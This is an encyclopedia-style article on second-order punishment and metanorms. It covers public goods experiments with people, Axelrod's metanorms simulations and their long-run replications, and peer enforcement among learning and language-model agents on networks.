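# Second-order punishment and metanorms among artificial agents

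## Cooperation, costly punishment and the second-order free-rider problem

Second-order punishment is the punishment of an agent for punishing, or failing to punish, somebody else. Usually, one member of a group breaks a rule, another sees it and does nothing, and a third penalises the bystander. A group that treats such inaction as an offence has a metanorm, a norm that violations must be punished. This section uses the political scientist Robert Axelrod's behavioural definition of a norm, which says that a norm exists where members of a group usually act in a certain way and are often punished when they don't. A sanction, or punishment, is any act that lowers another agent's payoff in response to what that agent did. It is costly if it also lowers the punisher's payoff.

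Punishment can make a group follow a useful rule, but the punisher often loses something by punishing, while everyone else shares the benefit. The study of second-order punishment and metanorms grew out of this puzzle, which economists, biologists and psychologists have worked on for decades, mostly with humans in mind. It now also concerns people who build systems of artificial agents, because they can choose whether to make the agents police one another.

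### The public goods game

Most of the research uses the public goods game, a small model of any project that benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, used a standard version with convenient numbers. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and pays a quarter of it to every player, regardless of what that player put in. A player who contributes *c* tokens, in a group that contributes *C* in total, therefore earns

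20 − *c* + 0.4 × *C*.

Each token in the pool brings 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so a player who cares only about income keeps everything, whatever the others do. If all four players contribute all their tokens, the pool grows from 80 to 128 and each ends with 32. If one player keeps the 20 tokens while the other three contribute, the pool grows from 60 to 96 and pays 24 to each player. The contributors end with 24, and the player who held back ends with 44. Taking the benefit of a shared effort without contributing to it is called free riding. Here it earns the free rider 12 tokens more than cooperating would have and costs each of the others 8.

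A second stage lets players see what the others contributed and pay to reduce someone's earnings. Each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. Since the free rider gained 12, fines that total more than 12 make free riding a losing choice. Somebody must pay more than 4 tokens to impose them, which in whole tokens means at least 5, enough to remove 15.

| Outcome, in tokens | Player D | Player A | Players B and C, each |
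|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| D free-rides, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| D free-rides, A pays 5 to punish | 29 | 19 | 24 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 |

### Why each contributor would rather that another paid

A's punishment leaves D with fewer tokens than D would have had by contributing. But A ends with 19 tokens, fewer than B and C, and fewer than the 20 each player would have had if no one had cooperated.

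Suppose the same four people play once more, and D, expecting another fine, now contributes. Over the two rounds A earns 19 + 32 = 51, while B and C each earn 24 + 32 = 56. If nobody had punished D and D had kept free riding, A, B and C would each have earned 48, so A gained 3 tokens by paying to punish D. But each of the three earns more if one of the others pays instead. If the players never meet again, A gets nothing back for the 5 tokens and, if only income matters, should not spend them.

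This is the second-order free-rider problem. A second-order free rider follows the norm but leaves others to punish violators. Price (2002) describes the provision of punishment as itself a public good, so the dilemma about contributing recurs as a dilemma about enforcing. The three contributors could agree to split the fee for punishing, at less than 2 tokens each, but each could then leave the others to honour the agreement. Outside the laboratory, punishers seldom pay a fee but face other burdens. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* gives possible retaliation and the expenditure of energy as examples.

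The problem arises even if no one calculates their own advantage. In an evolving population, where more successful types become more common, cooperators who never punish do better than those who do. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how the non-punishers gradually displace the punishers and how, once punishers are scarce, free riders can exploit the remaining cooperators.

An obvious remedy is to punish B and C for standing by, as Axelrod's metanorm proposes. To make B willing to spend slightly more than 4 tokens on punishing D, B must face a fine of slightly more than 4 for refusing. Each token spent on punishment removes three, so imposing that fine costs the enforcer about 1.4 tokens. The enforcer would also rather leave the job to somebody else, so anyone who neglects it must face a further fine, which costs roughly half a token to impose, and the same problem recurs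 at the next level. The cost falls by about two thirds at each level but never reaches zero, so a player who cares only about income will not punish at any level without the threat of a fine from the level above.

In a game with a known last stage, no agent punishes at that stage because doing so would lower its own payoff, so the threat of punishment there is empty. Agents then have no reason to punish at the stage before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage back to the first, where nobody contributes. *When Punishment Pays* therefore describes punishment as seeming to replace the puzzle of cooperation with "a new conundrum". Avoiding this result requires dropping one of the assumptions, such as that agents respond only to their own payoffs, or that enforcement falls to individuals rather than to an authority that members fund in advance.

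### What people do

People depart from this reasoning at both stages. In one-shot public goods games without punishment, subjects typically contribute 40 to 60% of their tokens, according to Fehr and Fischbacher's 2003 review, *The nature of human altruism*. Over ten anonymous rounds, however, contributions fall to low levels. Fehr and Fischbacher attribute this decline to the many people who will contribute if others do, but a little less than they expect others to give. Someone who expects the group to give 80% might give 50%, then give 30% in the next round after seeing contributions of about 50%. Cooperation can therefore collapse even when most of the group wanted it to continue.

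In the working paper *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) reported that subjects punished free riders heavily, even though it cost them money and brought no material gain, and that they punished more the further the target fell below the group's standard. In the version published in 2000, contributions ran at between 50 and 95% of the endowment with punishment and fell very low without it. Their best-known experiment, from 2002, changed group membership every round, and subjects still punished even though they could not expect to profit from the target's better behaviour later.

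In Pfattheicher and Keller's study, 182 men at a German university played six rounds of the game described above, with three-for-one punishment and new partners each time. Of these men, 75.3% paid at least once to punish someone who had contributed less than they had. The average player spent about 7 tokens on such punishment over the six rounds and put 78 of a possible 120 into the pool. Those who contributed more also tended to punish more, but the correlation was weak (0.21). Some of those who never punished may have had no partners who contributed less than they did.

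People will even pay to punish offences that did not affect them. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment in which one person divided 100 units with a recipient who had none, while an onlooker with 50 units could pay to fine the divider. Each unit the onlooker spent again took three from the person punished. 55% of onlookers punished divisions that gave the recipient less than half.

Toshio Yamagishi tested the second-order problem in the laboratory in 1986. *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam, 2014) describes a design in which subjects could voluntarily pay for a sanctioning institution. Enforcement was thus a separate good that each subject could fund or leave to the others. Contributions to the original public good rose markedly once sanctions were available. People will evidently fund enforcement to some extent, which a strict reading of the regress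 rules out.

That willingness declines when punishing costs too much. The experiment in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* followed groups of ten through successive generations of participants and varied the cost of punishing. At 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents, they fell and then recovered after three or four generations. At 5 cents, they had dropped to a fairly low level after nine generations. The second-order problem looks weak in experiments partly because experimenters set the cost of punishment low.

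Punishment can raise contributions without leaving a group better off, because both the punisher and the punished lose income. In the broadest test so far, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. They varied 14 features, such as group size, number of rounds and the cost of punishing, and compared otherwise identical games with and without punishment. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 represents a group in which nobody contributes and 1 represents full cooperation. In the second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the drop was not statistically significant.

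Results varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 under the worst conditions and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 under the best. Whether players could talk to each other was the most useful single feature for predicting whether punishment would raise or lower earnings. An enforcement scheme can therefore secure compliance and still leave players worse off, so it should not be judged by contributions alone.

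### Guala's objection

All of this evidence comes from games that experimenters designed, and in *Reciprocity* (2012) Guala questioned how widely it applies. He accepted a narrow reading of punishment experiments, on which they show that people are disposed to get angry at free riders and pay to punish them. But he found no good evidence for a wide reading, on which the experiments reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in ordinary life.

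Guala's case rests largely on ethnography. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among bushmen in Botswana. About 8% had bad consequences for the punishers, on a broad definition that included strained relations, and none of those cases concerned sharing or economic free riding. Most punishment was verbal. Guala also retells the story of Cephu, an Mbuti hunter in central Congo. Mbuti hunters close off part of the forest with a line of nets, and Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others to catch the first animal. The group mocked him, a headman quietly suggested that he leave if he thought himself too important for them, and the others took his meat and ate it. Cephu lost his gains, but no single person bore the burden of punishing him and nothing was destroyed.

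Guala distinguishes the absolute cost of punishing, which is what the punisher gives up, from the relative cost, which is how much worse the punisher does than those who did not punish. Both are 5 tokens in the worked example. When a whole camp punishes one man together, the relative cost can be close to zero, and the second-order free rider then has little or no advantage. Guala suggests that people pay to punish in the laboratory because it is usually the only way to show displeasure there, and because anonymity and the rules protect them from revenge.

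Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replied that these claims need qualification and that field evidence is hard to interpret. An effective threat seldom has to be carried out, so an observer may see little punishment in a group that depends on it. The Turkana, African pastoralists without central rulers, are also a harder case than the Mbuti. If a man shows cowardice in combat, his age-mates may beat him even if he did not endanger them, though the group first confers and decides that he has done wrong. The field record seems to fit organised punishment better than the lone player paying 5 tokens. The logic of the second-order problem still holds, but this evidence suggests that human groups cope partly by keeping the burden of enforcement small and sharing it.

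### Three kinds of artificial agent

Guala's worry takes a different form with artificial agents, because designers decide how much an agent gives up to punish another, what information agents receive and what else they can do. The question has become practical as agents that work for different owners begin to share markets, networks and other environments. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. They suggest studying peer incentives, by which agents reward or penalise one another, as one possible remedy.

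Research on such enforcement uses three kinds of agent. The oldest work simulates fixed strategies that evolve by selection. Each agent is little more than a rule, such as a probability of breaking the norm and a probability of punishing violations. A program lets the agents interact, adds up their payoffs and copies the more successful rules into the next generation, with occasional random changes. Agents don't learn during their lives. If punishers score lower than cooperators who never punish, punishing dies out, as in the evolutionary version of the problem.

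Agents trained by reinforcement learning try actions, receive a numerical reward and become more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high one. For these agents, the second-order free-rider problem is a learning problem, because punishing lowers the punisher's reward immediately, while any benefit comes later and is shared by everyone. Unless the designer adds a separate reward for punishing, training can remove the behaviour before the group benefits from it.

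A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly observes, decides and acts in an environment, often with a goal set by a prompt. In a public goods game, it might read the rules and the last round's contributions as text, then write how much to contribute and whom to fine. Its parameters usually stay fixed during the game, so low payoffs do not eliminate a habit of punishing as they would in the other two cases. The agent starts with tendencies from its training, which included a vast amount of human writing about fairness, blame and revenge, and the wording of the prompt can strengthen or weaken them. It may pay to punish where a payoff-maximiser would not, for much the same reason that Fehr and Gächter's subjects did, or it may leave a free rider unpunished when a fine would have earned back its cost.

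## Axelrod's metanorms game and its replications

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod tested the idea of punishing bystanders who don't punish violations. He simulated a population of 20 agents that evolved by selection and didn't reason about whether a threat was credible. He ran the version with this metanorm five times, and the norm held every time. When other researchers later rebuilt the program and ran it for far longer, the norm usually collapsed. This happened largely because selection stops favouring agents that would defend the norm when hardly anyone breaks it.

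### The game without a metanorm

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reconstructed the program from Axelrod's description. Every agent has a boldness, its readiness to break the norm, and a vengefulness, the probability that it punishes a violation it has seen. Each trait takes one of eight values (0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1), drawn at random at the start.

In each round, every agent gets one opportunity to break the norm. The program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that each other agent will see the violation. The agent knows *S* and breaks the norm if its boldness is greater than *S*. An agent with a boldness of 3/7 therefore breaks the norm at about three opportunities in seven, those where it is least likely to be seen. The violator gains 3 points and each of the other 19 agents loses 1, so the group loses 16 overall. Any agent that sees the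 violation may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the violator loses 9. Several agents can punish the same violation, and each loses the full 2 points.

After each generation of four rounds, an agent whose score is at least one standard deviation above the average leaves two copies, an agent at least one standard deviation below leaves none, and the rest leave one each. The program adds or removes agents at random to keep the population at 20. It stores each trait as three binary digits, and copying flips each digit with a probability of 1%. This gives slightly more than one mutation per generation across the population. Axelrod ran five simulations of 100 generations each.

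Boldness falls first because bold agents score badly and soon disappear. At the start, boldness and vengefulness both average about one half. If an agent breaks the norm when *S* is 0.5, each of the 19 others has a 50% chance of seeing it and, if it does, a 50% chance of punishing. The violator can expect 4.75 punishments, losing nearly 43 points to gain 3. At this level of vengefulness, a violation raises an agent's expected score only if *S* is below about 0.035.

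Vengefulness then falls too. Galan and Izquierdo show that punishing rarely helps an agent in a group this large, even though selection depends on relative scores and a punisher loses only 2 points while its target loses 9. The punisher loses points for every punishment it hands out, while each target loses points only for its own. If all the others were fully bold, a fully vengeful agent would expect to see half of their 19 violations and lose 19 points a round punishing them, while each target would lose only 4.5 points to it on average. As boldness falls, violations become rarer and this disadvantage shrinks, but agents that don't punish still do slightly better than those that do.

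The population now seems orderly because few agents break the norm, but few would punish a violation either. Once average vengefulness drops below about 0.05, an agent that takes every opportunity to break the norm outscores the rest. If nobody punishes at all and a mutation produces one fully bold agent, that agent earns 12 points in a generation while each of the others loses 4, so it leaves two copies of itself. Its descendants keep doubling and can fill the population in about half a dozen generations, by which time the norm has collapsed.

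After 100 generations, Axelrod's five runs had stopped at different points along this path. Two had collapsed, two had low boldness and low vengefulness, and one had low boldness and high vengefulness. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, got a similar mixture from ten runs. Two collapsed, one ended with low boldness and high vengefulness, and seven ended with both traits low. In one of the collapsing runs, boldness stayed low until around the 60th generation and then rose sharply to 1. When they extended the runs to a million generations, all ten collapsed. Galan and Izquierdo also found that the norm collapsed in almost all of their 1,000 runs. Axelrod was right that the option to punish violators does not protect a norm for long in this model, though his evidence was thin.

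### Adding the metanorm

The second version of the game makes inaction punishable. If an agent sees a violation and does nothing, each of the 18 agents other than the violator and the bystander has the same chance *S* of noticing. An agent that notices may punish the bystander, in which case it again loses 2 points and its target loses 9. One number, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* points out that if the two were governed separately, selection would wear away the willingness to punish bystanders.

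In the metanorms game, with average vengefulness at one half and *S* at 0.5, an agent that ignores a violation can expect 4.5 punishments, or a loss of about 40 points. It would lose only 2 points by punishing the violator. A vengeful agent now also loses points when it punishes bystanders, but early in a run the losses it avoids are much larger. Selection therefore removes lenient agents along with bold ones. In all five of Axelrod's runs, the population ended with high vengefulness and very low boldness.

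Axelrod added the condition that the population must start out vengeful enough. Where others seldom punish, a bystander who ignores a violation risks little, and an agent that tries to introduce enforcement alone does badly. In a population where everyone violates the norm at every opportunity and nobody else punishes, a single fully vengeful agent would lose 19 points a round punishing violators and another 228 punishing those who ignored the violations. Each of the others would lose about 59 points from its punishments, less than a quarter of its own loss. The metanorm makes it harder to reform a lawless population as well as to invade a vigilant one.

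Besides metanorms, Axelrod discussed several supports for norms, including the dominance of one group over another, internalisation, law and reputation.

### A million generations

In 1986, Axelrod did not have the computing power to analyze the model thoroughly. Galan and Izquierdo later ran the metanorms game 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had reported, but it then collapsed in more and more of them. Mahmoud and colleagues put the final share of runs that collapsed at nearly 70%.

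They also found that Axelrod's condition about the starting population does not matter in the long run. Each agent has one of 64 possible strategies, so the population of 20 has 64²⁰ possible states, about 10³⁶. Because mutation can turn any state into any other in a single step, though most such jumps are extremely unlikely, the share of time the population eventually spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short mathematical treatment of the same program, adds that this holds only because of mutation. Without it, a population in which everyone has the same strategy never changes, and the starting values determine which strategy that is.

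Mahmoud and colleagues ran the metanorms game without mutation. Vengefulness stayed high in almost all runs, but in some runs boldness also stayed high, so agents went on breaking the norm and punishing one another for it. The first generation determined the outcome, because agents that started out both bold and very vengeful could do better than timid agents of average vengefulness, and once they had taken over, no other kinds of agent remained to replace them.

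Galan and Izquierdo defend running the model for a million generations. They acknowledge that in many cases societies change too fast for the distant future of a fixed model to mean much, but reply that a generation in the model has no set length in real time. They also argue that a short run can only show that metanorms delay a collapse, which nobody would doubt, and that a long run is needed to test whether metanorms can prevent one. Their defense carries some weight for software agents, whose strategies may change much faster than human customs do.

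### Where boldness settles

To find out why the norm collapses, Galan and Izquierdo analysed a simplified version of the game in which the traits can take any value between 0 and 1. They looked for evolutionarily stable states, in which all agents have the same expected payoff and any single agent that changed its strategy would have a lower expected payoff than the others. The metanorms game has exactly two such states. In one, the norm has collapsed, and every agent has full boldness and no vengefulness. In the other, every agent has full vengefulness and a boldness of 4/169, or about 0.024.

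The odd fraction follows from the payoffs. Suppose everyone is fully vengeful and one mutant has a boldness of *b*. It breaks the norm in a proportion *b* of its opportunities, and since it acts only when *S* is below *b*, the average *S* of its violations is *b*/2. Each of the other 19 agents therefore sees and punishes it with a probability of *b*²/2 per opportunity. The mutant's expected payoff from its own violations is

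3*b* − 19 × 9 × *b*²/2 = 3*b* − 85.5*b*².

A small increase in boldness changes this at a rate of 3 − 171*b*. Each of the other agents loses 1 point whenever the mutant breaks the norm and pays 2 whenever it sees the violation, for an expected payoff of −*b* − *b*². The same increase in boldness changes that at a rate of −1 − 2*b*. What counts in evolution is whether the mutant gains on the rest, and it stops doing so when the two rates are equal:

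3 − 171*b* = −1 − 2*b*, so *b* = 4/169.

Bolder agents gain on the others below this value and fall behind above it. An agent maximizing only its own score would set its boldness lower, at 3/171, or about 0.018. Selection favours slightly more boldness because a violation also hurts the violator's competitors. The stable state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could raise its own payoff by changing strategy.

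At a boldness of 4/169, the 20 agents together break the norm about twice in the 80 opportunities of a generation. They do so only when *S* is below 0.024, and about four in five of these violations go entirely unseen.

### How leniency returns

That near-invisibility also makes failures to punish hard to detect, so lenient agents can gain an advantage. In a simplified case with a single violation in a fully vengeful population, a witness who punishes the violator loses 2 points. If the witness does nothing, each of 18 others notices with probability *S* and takes 9 points from it, for an expected loss of 18 × 9 × *S*, or 162*S*. The witness therefore loses fewer points on average by being lenient whenever *S* is below 2/162, or 1/81.

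In the full game, an agent has one level of vengefulness for all the violations it sees, so the average *S* of those violations matters. When the violators have boldness *b*, this average is 2*b*/3, because witnesses see the more visible violations more often. Setting it equal to 1/81 gives a boldness of 1/54, or about 0.019, below which an agent raises its own score by being lenient. Leniency also affects the other agents' scores, since they suffer fewer punishments but lose points when they punish the bystander. Including these effects lowers the threshold to about 0.014. The stable boldness of 0.024 is not far above either threshold.

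If boldness dips below the threshold, lenient agents start to gain an advantage. As they spread, fewer agents are willing to punish a bystander, so leniency becomes safe at higher levels of boldness too. When average vengefulness has halved, ignoring a single violation is advantageous up to an *S* of about 2/81 instead of 1/81. Boldness then recovers because violators meet less punishment, and the population moves towards collapse. Galan and Izquierdo call this region of very low boldness an escape route from the stable state.

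A further weakness of the actual program is that vengefulness can change at random. Boldness moves in steps of 1/7, so it can't take the value 4/169, and the population often sits at zero. No one then breaks the norm, all agents score the same, and vengefulness depends on which agents happen to leave more descendants. Mahmoud and colleagues give an example from a run in which all boldness was zero. Eleven agents had a vengefulness of 1, four had 0.8 and five had 0. A generation later the numbers were seven, five and eight, and average vengefulness had dropped from 0.71 to 0.55.

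Such drift can go in either direction, and it usually stops when a mutation makes an agent bolder, because violations then put lenient agents at a disadvantage again. But given enough generations, a bold mutant will appear when vengefulness is very low. The norm then collapses as it does in the game without a metanorm, and a lone enforcer faces the ruinous losses described earlier.

### Smaller sanctions and larger temptations

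The possible penalties in Axelrod's game far exceed the gain from a violation. In each round, an agent can gain 3 points from a violation but lose up to 171 for it. It can lose up to 3,078 more for failing to punish others, if it ignores 19 violations and all 18 potential enforcers catch it each time. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that people treat bystanders so harshly, citing Yamagishi and Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

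They therefore divided the payoffs for punishing bystanders by ten, so that the enforcer lost 0.2 points and the target 0.9, and changed nothing else. The stable state with full vengefulness disappeared and the norm collapsed quickly. Mahmoud and colleagues thought this result obvious, since a bystander caught once now lost 0.9 points but saved the 2 it would have lost by punishing. That is a fair criticism of the test as evidence against metanorms in general. But the test does show that any such scheme must make the expected loss from standing by greater than the loss from punishing. Keeping the same ratio between the enforcer's loss and the target's isn't enough to ensure that.

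Somewhat surprisingly, the norm held in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for breaking it from 3 points to 10. Reducing the punishment for violators had much the same effect. Both changes raise the stable level of boldness, and the larger reward raises it to 11/169 (about 0.065). Agents then break the norm somewhat more often and more visibly, and those that fail to punish are easier to catch.

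For each of the three sets of payoffs, the table gives the level of boldness that selection favours when everyone is fully vengeful and, at that level, the average loss from ignoring a violation one has seen. An agent that punishes the violator loses 2 points in each case.

| Payoffs | Favoured boldness | Average loss from standing by | Result in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's | 0.024 | 2.6 | Norm usually collapses, slowly |
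| Sanctions on bystanders cut tenfold | 0.024 | 0.26 | Norm collapses quickly |
| Reward for violation raised to 10 | 0.065 | 7.0 | Norm holds in almost all runs |

With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent that stands by loses only slightly more than one that punishes, so a small disturbance can make leniency the better strategy. With the larger reward, the agent that stands by loses more than three times as much.

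The steps of 1/7 in the program strengthen the effect. With a reward of 3, average vengefulness can drift down to about 0.36 before agents at the lowest non-zero level of boldness outscore agents that never break the norm. With a reward of 10, these mild violators gain the advantage when vengefulness is still a little above 0.9. They spread early, their violations expose the lenient agents, and vengefulness rises again before it has fallen far.

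Galan and Izquierdo concluded that metanorms may more easily enforce norms that people have strong reasons to break. This only partly benefits the group, because it keeps its enforcers only by suffering real violations at a low but steady rate. The finding also suggests that a system of artificial agents that has gone a long time without violations may have lost much of its ability to respond to one, at least if the agents change in ways that don't depend on how well they enforce norms.

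### Mutation, selection and ties

Other tests changed details that seem to have little to do with norms. Galan and Izquierdo lowered the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1%, or about one mutation every eight generations. The norm collapsed much sooner and more permanently. By Mahmoud and colleagues' account, populations approached collapse after about 25,000 generations instead of 300,000. Mutation creates the occasional bold agent, whose violations give enforcers an advantage. With fewer mutations, vengefulness has more time to drift before another bold agent appears.

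That explanation doesn't cover everything Mahmoud and colleagues found in their own version of the program. At a mutation rate of 0.1%, 20 of 50 runs collapsed within 400,000 generations, but at 0.01% none did. Over a million generations, collapse was most common at a rate of around 0.5%, occurring in eight of ten runs. They did not establish why collapse becomes more common and then less common as the mutation rate increases, and ten runs at each rate are too few to show the exact pattern.

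Galan and Izquierdo also tried three alternatives to Axelrod's rule for which agents are copied into the next generation. The first repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score. The second makes an agent's chance of being copied proportional to how far its score exceeds the lowest in the population. The third makes two copies of every agent whose score is at or above the average and none of the rest. All three favour successful agents, as Axelrod intended, but they also make the next generation's composition more random, so vengefulness can drift faster. Under the first rule, the norm collapsed early, and the long-run probability of finding it collapsed was close to one.

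The treatment of ties mattered almost as much. Axelrod's rule gives two copies to agents at least one standard deviation above the average. When no one breaks the norm, all scores and the standard deviation are zero, so every agent qualifies. In that case, Galan and Izquierdo's program made 40 agents and discarded 20 at random, so even a population that kept the norm was randomly resampled every generation. Mahmoud and colleagues thought this defeated the rule's purpose of rewarding better scores. They gave each agent a single copy in such cases and changed nothing else. After a million generations, 128 of 1,000 runs ended in collapse, about 13% instead of nearly 70%.

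So the claim that metanorms usually fail depends on arbitrary choices, just as Axelrod's claim that they succeed did. Neither percentage is an estimate for any real group. When metanorms fail, they fail in the same way under either rule. Vengefulness drifts down while there is nothing to punish, a bold agent appears when vengefulness is low, and the population doesn't recover.

### Agents that learn for themselves

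An evolving population is a poor model of many computer systems, because copying successful strategies requires someone to know every agent's score and read the private strategies of the successful ones. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, object to both assumptions because no central authority sees everything in the systems they consider. Examples are file-sharing networks, where users save bandwidth by downloading files without offering any, and wireless sensor networks, where a device saves energy by not passing on its data. They also object that agents in Axelrod's game can punish a bystander without having seen the original violation, and they allow only agents that saw it to do so.

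Later versions let each agent learn from its own experience. Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues describe one learning rule in *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, in which an agent keeps three running scores. The first is what the agent has gained from breaking the norm minus what it has lost through punishment for doing so. If this total is negative, the agent lowers its boldness, and otherwise it raises it. The other two scores record what the agent has lost by punishing others and what it has lost by sparing them. If it has lost more by punishing, it lowers its vengefulness, and if it has lost more by sparing, it raises it. The two traits can also go into a language model's instructions, as in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), which gave them to GPT-4 as scores out of seven.

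Each change is at most 1/7, and its size depends on how the latest result compares with the best or worst in the agent's history. Occasionally an agent also picks new values at random, so that it doesn't settle too early on a poor strategy.

Learning directly addresses one cause of collapse, the random drift of vengefulness when agents see no violations. In the evolving population, vengefulness can drift during such periods. A learning agent's vengefulness stays the same because the agent has lost no payoff by punishing or by failing to punish. However, a witness still has to choose between punishing and looking away. If violations are so hard to see that bystanders go uncaught, an agent will learn that punishing lowers its payoff more than looking away does, and its vengefulness will fall.

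The same work replaced Axelrod's fixed penalty with one that depends on the offender's record. A fixed penalty is too harsh for some agents and too mild for others. If a file-sharing network blocks members who don't share, a short block may be enough to reform one member, while another would tolerate a long one. Blocking the first for longer than necessary deprives the network of a useful participant. In the adaptive scheme, the punisher remembers an offender's recent decisions and bases the penalty on both the number and the proportion that broke the norm. It punishes persistent offenders more severely and reduces the penalty as they improve. The punisher also loses less when it punishes mildly. Older decisions drop out of its memory, so they no longer add to a reformed agent's penalty.

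Such a scheme needs agents that meet repeatedly. Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues report that it works when agents interact only with a fixed set of neighbours, whose records they come to know. When any agent can interact with any other, most encounters are between strangers, so direct experience is of little use. In that setting, their agents did better by relying on reputation, which is information about an offender from other agents.

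### Metanorms on networks

Restricting who can see whom affects the metanorm more than it affects ordinary punishment, because punishing a violator requires seeing one agent, while punishing a bystander for not punishing the violator requires seeing two. Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed 50 agents on each of 6,000 networks and ran the game for 50,000 generations with Axelrod's payoffs. A violation still hurt everyone, but only agents linked directly to the violator could punish it. To punish a bystander, an agent needed links to both the bystander and the violator, who also had to be linked to each other.

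A star network is one extreme. Every outer agent is linked only to the central agent, so the network contains no triangles. The central agent can see everyone's violations, but no one can punish it for ignoring them, so the metanorm has no effect. In Axelrod's original game, every agent is linked to every other, so any three agents form a triangle.

The simulations confirmed this. For a given average number of links, populations with more triangles spent more time with the norm in place, defined as an average boldness of at most 1/7 and an average vengefulness of at least 6/7. For a given number of triangles, additional links made the norm less likely to last. Each link adds a neighbour whose violations an agent may have to punish, but only a link that completes a triangle also adds someone who will punish the agent for not doing so.

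In the three networks that the study examined closely, the population spent 95% of its time in collapse in one, about half in another and 5% in the third. Averages did not explain every result, since some sparse networks kept the norm although the mathematical analysis predicted that they would not. Galán and colleagues suggest that small, tightly connected clusters may have established the norm locally, and that it could then spread from them.

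*Establishing norms with metanorms over interaction topologies* (Mahmoud et al., 2017) reports that norms could become established on lattices, where agents have links only to those near them, and on small-world networks, which add a few long-distance links. They did not become established on scale-free networks, in which most agents have few links and a handful of hubs have very many. The study attributes this failure to the hubs and changes the model to handle them. A hub may have dozens of violators to punish, losing 2 points each time, and if its neighbours have few links among themselves, hardly any agents can punish it for failing to do so.

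## What keeps enforcers enforcing

Under Axelrod's metanorm, an agent risks punishment for ignoring a violation, but not for failing to punish another agent that ignored one. Agents in Axelrod's program kept punishing these bystanders because a single number governed how they treated both violators and bystanders. An agent could become lenient towards bystanders only by becoming lenient towards violators too, and the others would punish it for that.

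### Linked sanctions

Axelrod thought the system could unravel if agents' readiness to punish bystanders were not tied to their readiness to punish violators. Suppose each agent has a separate probability of punishing bystanders, which Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, call metavengeance. An agent that punishes violators but spares bystanders saves 2 points each time, and nobody can penalise it. The spared bystander keeps 9 points it would have lost, but this raises the average score of the 19 other agents by less than half a point, so the agent that spared it still comes out ahead. Metavengeance therefore declines. Witnesses then risk little by ignoring violations, so vengefulness declines too, and breaking the norm becomes advantageous.

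Prietula and Conway let boldness, vengefulness and metavengeance evolve separately in 100 runs of 1,000 generations, and the norm held. Boldness, vengefulness and the number of violations did not differ significantly from runs in which vengefulness and metavengeance were linked. Metavengeance ended up about 40% lower than vengefulness, which they saw as a gain in efficiency because the group put less effort into policing its enforcers.

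It is less clear why metavengeance survived at all, but mutation probably explains much of it. A trait that has no effect on scores averages about 0.5, because it starts there and random changes keep pulling it back. If vengefulness was near its maximum, as in Axelrod's runs, a metavengeance level 40% lower is about 0.6. Even 0.5 is enough to make punishing violators worthwhile. Boldness moves in steps of 1/7, so the violations that witnesses see from the least bold violators have an average *S* of 2/21. With metavengeance at 0.5, a bystander who doesn't punish one can expect to lose 18 × 9 × 2/21 × 0.5, or about 7.7 points, compared with 2 points for punishing the violator. An orderly population also has few bystanders to punish, so selection against metavengeance is weak.

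The result may not last. Even with the link, the norm usually took far longer than 1,000 generations to collapse, so these runs can show little more than that the norm does not collapse quickly.

Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi proposed a different link in 1994, between punishing violators and following the norm. In their simulations, agents that were less inclined to break the norm were more inclined to punish, and cooperation could survive without a metanorm. An agent that became less willing to punish also became more willing to break the norm, and the others punished it for its violations. But this link assumes there are no second-order free riders. In Pfattheicher and Keller's experiment, contributing and punishing were only weakly correlated.

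### Two groups of unequal power

The link matters more when the population is divided. Axelrod also tried a game with two groups, and Prietula and Conway repeated it with 20 strong agents and 10 weak ones. A violation hurts only the other group, and only that group can punish it. A weak violator loses 9 points to each strong agent that punishes it, while a strong violator loses only 3 to each weak agent. If everyone in the other group sees the violation and punishes it, a weak violator loses 180 points and a strong violator loses 30. Each group punishes its own bystanders, and agents copy successful strategies only from their own group.

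Axelrod found that without a metanorm, even the strong group's members left enforcement to one another, so both groups ended up bold and lenient. With a metanorm, the strong group could restrain the weak one more easily than the reverse. Prietula and Conway found the same asymmetry, but neither group met their threshold for an established norm, which was average boldness below 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 7. Adding the metanorm lowered average boldness, but it stayed above 3.5 in both groups.

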